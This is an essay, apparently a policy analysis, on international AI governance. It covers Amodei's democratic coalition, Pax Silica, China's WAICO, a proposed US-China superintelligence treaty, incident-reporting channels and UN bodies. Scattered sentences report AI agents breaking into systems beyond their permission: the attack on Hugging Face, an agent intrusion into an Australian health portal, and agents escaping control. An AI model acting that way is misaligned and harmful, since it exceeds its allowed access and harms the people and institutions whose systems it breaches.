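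In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version of this approach for AI, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by developing it quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the benefits than continuing to compete.

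In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He argues that nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people, so a country that won the race would not control what it had built. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that the alliances before the First World War turned a local conflict into a general one. It also criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself.

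By June 2026 the plan was broader. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate their safety rules, speed up the approval of new medicines, defend each other against attack, and share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, as in Kant's league. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then welcome other countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it didn't, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression.

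Amodei uses regime type to decide who starts the coalition, and standards to decide who joins later. One standard is that members must reject AI-powered repression. This concerns how a state treats its own people, but it isn't quite a regime test, because a monarchy could meet it without holding elections. China's government, however, could hardly meet it without changing how it rules.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described an even stricter position, that people can no longer accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful enough. He presented this as a possible view and didn't clearly adopt it. Anyone who held it could accept a despotism as a temporary member at most.

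### A coalition against China and an agreement with it

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, Amodei called for slower progress in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He added that the steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

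In November, Amodei (2026) restated the last step, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the two governments' plan for a channel to report AI incidents.

Under this plan, China would stay outside the coalition, at least for now, and make a separate safety agreement with countries that continued to deny it chips. A safety agreement and chip restrictions are compatible in principle. From 1949 until after the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and the United States signed arms control treaties with Moscow during those years.

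By the 1970s, though, the Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States, whereas China has far less computing power. Amodei sees the export controls as protecting a lead that lets the democracies slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Beijing could see an agreed slowdown combined with these measures as a way of keeping China in second place. China might still accept limits on a few very dangerous practices, because an accident would hurt it too, but it has less reason to accept a general slowdown.

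Amodei's language may make agreement harder. In his letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He concedes that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but he would put more emphasis on dangers that both sides recognise.

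Amodei has a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese laboratories, because those laboratories compete with Anthropic. But not all of his proposals would increase Anthropic's profits, since a slowdown that applied to every company would cost Anthropic money too.

### Where the border of democracy lies

Anyone starting a coalition with democracies has to decide which states count as democracies. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a Lowy Institute article that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, asks whether Amodei's coalition would include Turkey and India, and warns that members could be fighting over admission before the coalition is set up.

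The United States had this trouble when President Joe Biden invited about 110 governments to an online Summit for Democracy in December 2021. He included Iraq, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but left out Singapore and Hungary, which belongs to both the European Union and NATO. Pakistan declined, apparently to avoid offending China. The guests received little more than a chance to make speeches, so a list that also decided who could buy advanced chips would have caused far more argument.

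The Lowy article favours regional groups because they have fewer members with more similar positions and can agree faster. Starting with them would also avoid the dispute over who counts as a democracy, since their membership is already settled. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), for example, includes democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy, and is adding AI provisions to a binding agreement on digital trade. A country that broke such rules could lose access to a market, which is a stronger incentive than a voluntary promise. But Southeast Asia has no frontier AI laboratory, so ASEAN could set good rules for fake videos in election campaigns, a local worry the article mentions, without affecting how anyone trains the most dangerous systems.

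### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that controls much of what AI needs. According to ChinaTechNews, its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By summer 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union had also joined, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI.

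On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

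The text, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together. Sensitive technology means the goods, software, materials and knowledge behind AI that could give "hostile actors" a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories also want to depend less on any one supplier and to resist economic coercion and what they call non-market practices.

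They plan five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what these groups could achieve in the next six months.

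The declaration does not limit what a laboratory may train or require it to report accidents. The working group on security could address these issues, but the declaration mainly protects the members' technology from others. Pax Silica therefore has advantages that could attract new members to a federation, but lacks the rules they would need to accept. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean defends the group but acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

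The list of Pax Silica signatories also shows that regime type doesn't determine membership. Nord and colleagues class four of the ten as autocracies: India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's emir holds most of the power. The country first elected part of its legislative council in 2021 and abolished those elections by referendum in 2024. Canada has freely elected its governments for well over a century, yet Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica leaves it out.

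The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" in the declaration, which doesn't mention democracy. Alignment here seems to mean siding with the United States on technology and being useful to it. The Emirates have money, energy and room for data centres. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) mentions a planned American-Emirati AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirates did have to accept conditions, but these concerned China rather than elections. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, agreed to remove its Chinese equipment as part of the arrangements for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024.

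A test of alignment differs from the conduct test that fits Kant's league. It measures whether a state supports a particular power, so a peaceful and honest state could fail it.

Amodei's coalition and Pax Silica overlap on chips but not on repression, because the Emirates and Qatar would find it hard to meet his standard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among his worries, since their governments could seize the equipment and use the AI themselves. He considers this a much smaller danger than China. (Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was among the investors in Anthropic's funding round of September 2025.)

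### Whether chip controls attract anyone

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing these countries can withhold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted exports of some of their own chipmaking machines.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip export controls to the whole world. Under its rule, the United States and 18 close partners, all of them democracies, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes couldn't buy them at all. All other countries faced limits, including democracies such as Poland, Switzerland and India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and preferred to make deals with individual governments, including the United Arab Emirates.

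A threat to withhold chips works only if outsiders believe it. In December 2025, just as Pax Silica began, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia could legally sell there before, though it wasn't Nvidia's best chip. The next month, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

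The allies disagree too. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would further restrict Chinese customers' access to older chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and to repairs for them. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill. ASML earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe, so losing Chinese customers would hurt it. Carothers expected this kind of disagreement. The Dutch and American governments have similar constitutions but different companies to protect.

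Controls also encourage the excluded country to make its own chips. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* cites an Associated Press report that the controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to stress this, but the claim is plausible, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia turn to its local competitors. Amodei believed in January 2026 that China was still several years behind in making the best chips in large numbers. If both are right, the controls can slow China for some years, but membership will become less valuable to China as its own chips improve.

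### China's organisation

Outsiders can also form their own group. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia, signed as founders on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to a South China Morning Post count that ChinaTechNews repeats.

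In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared China's plans for WAICO with 14 other international bodies and documents on AI. The plans are based on benefit to people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety, fairness and open cooperation. Any sovereign state could join, whatever its values. Guey and colleagues added points for emphasising sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted points for emphasising rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2.

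Those scores describe what China had promised, because Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finished their draft in June 2026, before the organisation existed. The planned organisation had only one of the five things they looked for (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership). It has since acquired members and a secretariat.

On paper, this comes closer to the inclusive reading of Kant than Pax Silica does, because any independent state may join. But China's main offer is help with development. Its president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. Joining is easy partly because members don't seem to have to give anything up, whereas a federation meant to prevent disasters would have to require more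 of its members.

The Strategist, published by an Australian defence think tank, describes the organisation as a way for China to export its illiberal norms and urges democracies to write the rules first. Yet Indonesia and Malaysia hold competitive elections. Their governments may simply want the training, and may not want either great power to write the rules without them.

### Whether one club creates another

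China proposed its organisation five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so Pax Silica can't have caused the proposal, and the two groups aren't a simple case of an exclusive club provoking a rival. But American chip controls came almost three years before the proposal, and the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly wealthy governments founded in 2020 on the basis of "shared democratic values", is older still.

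Guey and colleagues describe the Chinese organisation as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. On that account, earlier Western clubs and controls contributed to its founding. But China had wanted for years to write international rules for AI, and it might have founded the organisation even if every Western body had welcomed it. Pax Silica may have helped the organisation grow from 29 members to 38, though free training is enough to explain why a poor country would join.

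The American government seems to be reacting to China as well. ChinaTechNews reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries behind the AI opportunities statement against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated and didn't name China or its organisation, and the State Department hadn't sent it by mid-August.

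The US government describes Pax Silica as a way to reduce dependence on suppliers who might exploit it, and denies that it wants to isolate any country. But Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented it in a talk at the Hudson Institute as part of winning the AI race. VOA (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to ideological dividing lines and to "closed, exclusive groupings" when asked about the San Francisco Declaration. The complaint about exclusiveness is fairer than the one about ideology, since four of the ten signatories are autocracies.

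So far, some countries belong to both groups. Science and Technology Daily cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, as finding that many middle powers are "joining everything". If Washington or Beijing made them choose, the world would move closer to the two opposed federations that Archibugi feared. While they can belong to both, a country friendly with members of each group can at least carry proposals between them.

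### How the Montreal Protocol reached everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of trade limits helping an agreement spread worldwide. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and to stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. The threat was believable because the parties benefited from carrying it out. If they had kept trading with outsiders, factories outside the treaty would have taken over the business that their own factories were giving up.

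China and India stayed out despite the threats because they thought it unfair to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help these countries pay for the change, with extra money if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

From the start, the Montreal Protocol included states that were not like-minded. The Soviet Union signed in the first year, after negotiators added a clause that let it count factories it was still building. The parties could also exempt a non-member from the trade limits if it showed that it obeyed the rules. Taiwan, which lacked the recognition it needed to join, followed the rules anyway to protect its exports.

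AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. Companies could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost, and some of the largest producers expected to profit from selling the substitutes. A government that gives up a frontier AI system has no comparable substitute. CFCs also gave nobody a military advantage. Finally, no government has an estimate for AI like the one American officials made for CFCs. They calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancers, even if many other countries did nothing.

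Customs officers can stop shipments of CFCs, though smugglers did get some through. They can stop chips in much the same way, but not the weights of a model that anyone can download. An AI agreement could therefore apply similar trade limits to hardware more easily than to software.

The most important difference is that the parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted outsiders to join and told them how to escape the trade limits, whereas the American chip controls are meant to keep China behind. The controls may weaken China, but they give it no reason to join an agreement, because the United States hasn't offered to lift them if China accepts safety rules.

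An agreement closer to Montreal would allow chip sales to any state that kept the safety rules and let inspectors check how it used the chips. Amodei would probably object that China could use the same chips for weapons or surveillance while obeying every limit on training. Inspectors would have to rule that out too, which is much harder than checking the size of a training run. The members could start by offering a limited number of chips in monitored data centres and stop deliveries if China broke the terms, though they couldn't take back what China had already learned from using them.

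## Agreements that include China from the start

A deal that gave China chips in return for following safety rules would need rules that China could accept, and Chinese officials are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. States could negotiate the rules in at least three ways, none of which requires members to have a particular form of government. The United States and China could agree on the rules between themselves and then recruit everyone else. Other governments could start without either of them and try to bring both in later. Or all states could negotiate together at the United Nations.

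### A treaty run by two governments

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good evidence that they could build such a system safely.

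They start with the United States and China because a smaller pause wouldn't last. If only the United States stopped, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Both founders would have to end training above the treaty's limit, declare their chips, let each other's inspectors into their data centres and ban some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under these terms.

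Any state could join, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections of sites that another member finds suspicious. It could act only if both governments agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, that body's director could change a training limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval, and either government could veto it.

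A strict reading of the consensus rule would let China and the United States each block challenge inspections on their own territory. Each would still gather its own intelligence about the other, but the most important members would be the hardest to inspect.

Other states would have reasons to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while non-members couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If these incentives weren't enough, members could impose sanctions or refuse visas. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, they could disrupt the project.

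Scher and colleagues also suggest how to include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but couldn't sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan could make much the same arrangement for AI as it has for nuclear non-proliferation. It doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

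Kant would have found the membership rule familiar, since it depends only on what states do with AI, but he would have objected to the pressure on outsiders. His league doesn't penalise states for staying out, whereas a state outside this coalition would lose its chips and might still have to obey the ban. The best defence of this pressure is that a state building superintelligence would endanger every other state, and Kant did think that people within reach of each other may insist on a common law. But he didn't let states enforce that demand against one another, so the draft is closer to the coercive federation he proposed in 1784.

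### Approval from Washington and Beijing

Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model, above 10²² operations but below the treaty's ban. Unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work, the university would have to submit its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to be present and approve the training in writing. Brazil would have no vote on the threshold and no veto of its own.

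Brazil could consent to all this by joining, but Buchanan and Keohane give little weight to the consent of a weak democracy that can't realistically stay out. A country threatened with losing access to chips would be in that position. In their view, two governments would be making rules for the whole world, and people in most countries would have no way to hold those governments accountable.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Before signing, the other states obtained a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament, stronger language on sharing civilian nuclear technology, and a first term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. Nearly every state eventually joined, though many complain that the nuclear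 powers never kept their side of the bargain.

Two rivals can therefore draft a treaty without keeping final control over its terms. An AI treaty could include a similar term, and a date by which the Council must admit other members. Scher and colleagues allow for a larger Council but want to keep it small, because a rule that needs everyone's agreement gets harder to change with each new member. That is a fair concern when training methods change every few months, but a weaker reason for giving an American and a Chinese inspector control over a hospital's model in São Paulo.

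They also consider whether the treaty would encourage authoritarian rule, since governments would be tracking chips and researchers. They reply that doing nothing is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence that obeyed them. This reply depends on superintelligence being close. If it is fifty years away, people would live with the monitoring for decades before the danger was near.

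### A channel for bad news

Nothing like this treaty exists yet, and Scher and colleagues say that neither government has the will for it. So far, the two governments have agreed mostly to hold talks.

The United States and China held an official meeting on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

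The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. At a summit in Beijing that May, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

After another summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the U.S. and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

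The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have met Chan's threshold.

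In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as still being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were supposed to settle the channel's details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the channel was working.

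A channel that works in calm periods can still fail in a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it. On 2 and 3 November 2026, their armed forces held the first meeting of a new crisis communication group. If Beijing cut the AI channel during the next dispute over Taiwan, both sides would lose it when they were most likely to mistake a rogue agent for a deliberate attack.

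Governments agreed on something similar for nuclear accidents in 1986. That April, the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By the end of October, a convention was in force that requires members to report any accident likely to send dangerous radiation across a border. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it. Agreement took only six months because all governments wanted to be warned of accidents and the duty to report them required little.

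A warning about an AI accident may be riskier to give than one about a nuclear accident, since an honest account of how an agent escaped could show a rival what the agent can do. A secret accident in an AI laboratory also wouldn't set off alarms abroad, as Chernobyl's radiation did in Sweden. And a channel between two governments leaves out most of the possible victims. Australia, for example, is not part of the channel, but it blamed an OpenAI agent for one of the intrusions of 2026, into an Australian government health data portal.

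### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act on its own in major military operations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

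The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. It mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks either. It is hard to hold China to the agreement when only the US has described it.

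Even on Bessent's account, the promise doesn't specify how closely a human must be involved. An officer who approves a whole day of drone strikes in the morning is "involved", and so is one who approves each strike separately, though the second arrangement would restrain an army far more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside inspector can count missiles but would have trouble telling whether a person had considered a target or only pressed a button.

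Trump went further the same week. *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as announcing "joint guardrails" and saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither government has published a text.

Defenders of such small steps can argue that larger agreements have to start small. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the nuclear promise of 2024 as "a breaking of the seal". Two years later, under a different American president, the leaders at least discussed a wider version. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

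But states can build on a modest agreement only if it sets an actual rule. The 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline agreement was also modest, but its written memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route. A short signed statement of which weapons the Shenzhen understanding covers and what counts as human involvement would be more useful than another summit announcement.

### Governments that don't want to wait

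Other governments have reason to be impatient. In September 2026, a wider group that did not include the United States or China issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Several signatories are not democracies, so regime type did not keep them out, just as it did not keep the United Arab Emirates out of Pax Silica.

A weakness of such a group is that most frontier laboratories are outside its jurisdiction. Even if every signatory complied fully, OpenAI and Moonshot could carry on as before. Most governments therefore give up very little by signing, much as they would by signing a ban on training systems they couldn't train anyway.

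The group could still have influence as a customer. American and Chinese companies want to sell their models abroad, and the American ones also want sites and electricity for their data centres. If thirty countries refused to buy from any laboratory that didn't report its serious incidents to them, losing all those markets might change a company's behaviour, though losing one small market wouldn't. The rule would apply equally to American and Chinese firms. It wouldn't work on open-weight models that people download without paying. Members would also have to be willing to lose access to the best models, and each would be tempted to exempt its own hospitals or army.

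Some democracies have asked for more than voluntary promises. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said in November that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham wants global standards for regulating AI to be the theme of the leaders' summit, with Britain mediating between Washington and Beijing. But an official who spoke to journalists about the preparations named debt and international finance as a main focus.

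### Everyone at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI that are open to the whole world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country. They serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others can discuss the subject. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

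Neither body asks a state to limit, report or open anything. The panel could still become important, because governments can refuse an agreement in good faith while experts disagree about the danger. If American, Chinese and other scientists on the panel agreed that a certain kind of system was too risky to train, refusing to discuss a limit would look much less reasonable. Climate scientists played a similar role in climate negotiations, although decades of agreement among them haven't led to large enough cuts in emissions.

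The UN's rules for state behaviour in cyberspace are the closest precedent for a universal agreement between these adversaries. Russia introduced the first resolution on the subject in 1998. The first group of government experts, which worked from 2004 to 2005, couldn't agree on a report, but later groups produced reports in 2010 and 2013. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Two of the norms are that a state shouldn't damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime and that it shouldn't knowingly let attackers use its territory.

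Their successors failed to agree in 2017. The following year the General Assembly set up two rival groups. The United States favoured one, and Russia proposed the other, which every state could join. Both finished in 2021, and both kept the eleven norms. In July 2025 the members agreed to create a permanent body. It had taken 17 years to agree on the norms and 27 to agree on a permanent place to discuss them. A federation that planned a pause of a few months couldn't wait that long.

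States also broke the norms. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that the United States and Britain later attributed to Russian military intelligence. More recently, the United States has accused China of hiding in the computer systems of American power and water companies so it could disrupt them in a war, but China denies this.

The victims could cite the agreed norms in their complaints, which helps somewhat when they want allies to join in sanctions. But the norms came with no inspectors and no procedure for deciding who had broken them. The cyber negotiations are good evidence that hostile governments of every type can agree on what states should do, but not that such agreements restrain anyone.

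### Who wants global rules

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it. His government planned to press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have the central role and called China's AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

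In public, China has been more willing than the United States to accept common rules on AI. We would expect the opposite if republics were naturally readier to accept such rules. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and many American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay, both of which elect their governments, voted against. A year earlier, China signed the statement at the Paris AI summit, while the United States and Britain refused.

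Neither democracies nor autocracies have a single view on common rules. Canada and most European countries want them, and so do many autocracies. Someone could object that the American refusals came as the country was becoming less democratic, but the United States and China have also changed their positions without changing their constitutions. In 2024, American officials wanted to discuss limits and Chinese officials distrusted the Americans' motives. Sullivan says the Chinese "naturally" see an American proposal for limits as a trap.

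A country's position in the AI race explains its stance on global rules better than its form of government does. The United States is ahead, and Trump fears that global rules would hold it back. China is behind, so it gains if the leader slows down, and it can count on many friendly votes at the UN. It also risks little by praising rules that Washington is certain to block. Nobody has yet offered China a treaty with inspectors, so its support for governance in principle is weak evidence that it would sign one.

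American policy could also change quickly. Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Most of her colleagues may disagree. Still, it would be a mistake for a negotiator to assume that the United States will always oppose limits, just as it was a mistake in 2024 to assume that it would always propose them.

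The G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The official agenda treats AI mainly as a source of innovation and growth. In July, unnamed sources described the summit as a good backdrop for another Trump–Xi meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. 1news.az's *Azerbaijan invited to the G20 summit* lists Azerbaijan, Vietnam, Qatar and the Emirates as guests along with Norway, Ireland and Finland, so invitations don't seem to depend on regime type. The heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who usually attend, weren't invited, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit a globális csúcsra* (2026). That is consistent with a host who would rather deal with governments than with international organisations.

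### Using safety talks to get ahead

China and the United States each suspect the other of using safety talks to gain an advantage, and each has some evidence. In 2024 the Chinese delegation used a meeting on AI risk to complain about export controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington wanted talks only because it feared losing the race. Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" and calls Chinese models dangerous.

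Who gains from a limit also depends on its form. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries stop at a fixed ceiling, China reaches it a little later and the American lead disappears. If both slow to half their speed, the United States stays ahead. An American negotiator would therefore prefer a slowdown and a Chinese negotiator would prefer a ceiling, even if both were sincere about safety. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling, which is one reason it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept their treaty.

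Self-interested countries can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union each tried to protect their strongest weapons in arms control talks and still signed treaties. But self-interest does suggest starting with measures that help both the United States and China, whichever is ahead. One is an early warning when an AI agent has escaped. Another is a mutual promise not to publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, since terrorists threaten both countries.

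Pacing AI development in general is different, because it can't be separated from the race between the United States and China. Even an offer of chips might not persuade China to accept a slowdown that preserved the American lead. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, so China may want better ones or prefer to build its own.

### Membership by task

Governments can divide the work of AI governance among groups with different members, and they have already done so. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, China signed the opening declaration but was absent from the smaller group that agreed with leading companies the next day on testing new models. One proposal for later summits would make this division explicit. States with frontier laboratories could negotiate about extreme dangers in one track while a much larger group discussed uses and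 benefits in another.

The government institutes that test AI have their own network. It began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Commission, and its members try out common methods of testing the same models. Singapore and Kenya belong to it, as well as the United States, Britain and Japan, but China doesn't. China's absence from this work does avoidable harm. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one measured a model's hacking ability differently, they couldn't agree on whether either had crossed a limit. The network could share its methods with Chinese testers without giving them the models or the most dangerous test questions.

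A federation could choose its members for each task in the same way:

| Task | Who must take part | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | The United States and China at first, then any state that an incident could reach | A warning costs little and is useless to a government that doesn't receive it |
| Limits on dangerous systems | Every state with a frontier developer, with a special arrangement for Taiwan | One developer outside the limits can undo them |
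| Inspection | Every state that the limits bind, with rivals among the inspectors | Neither Washington nor Beijing will rely on the other's word |
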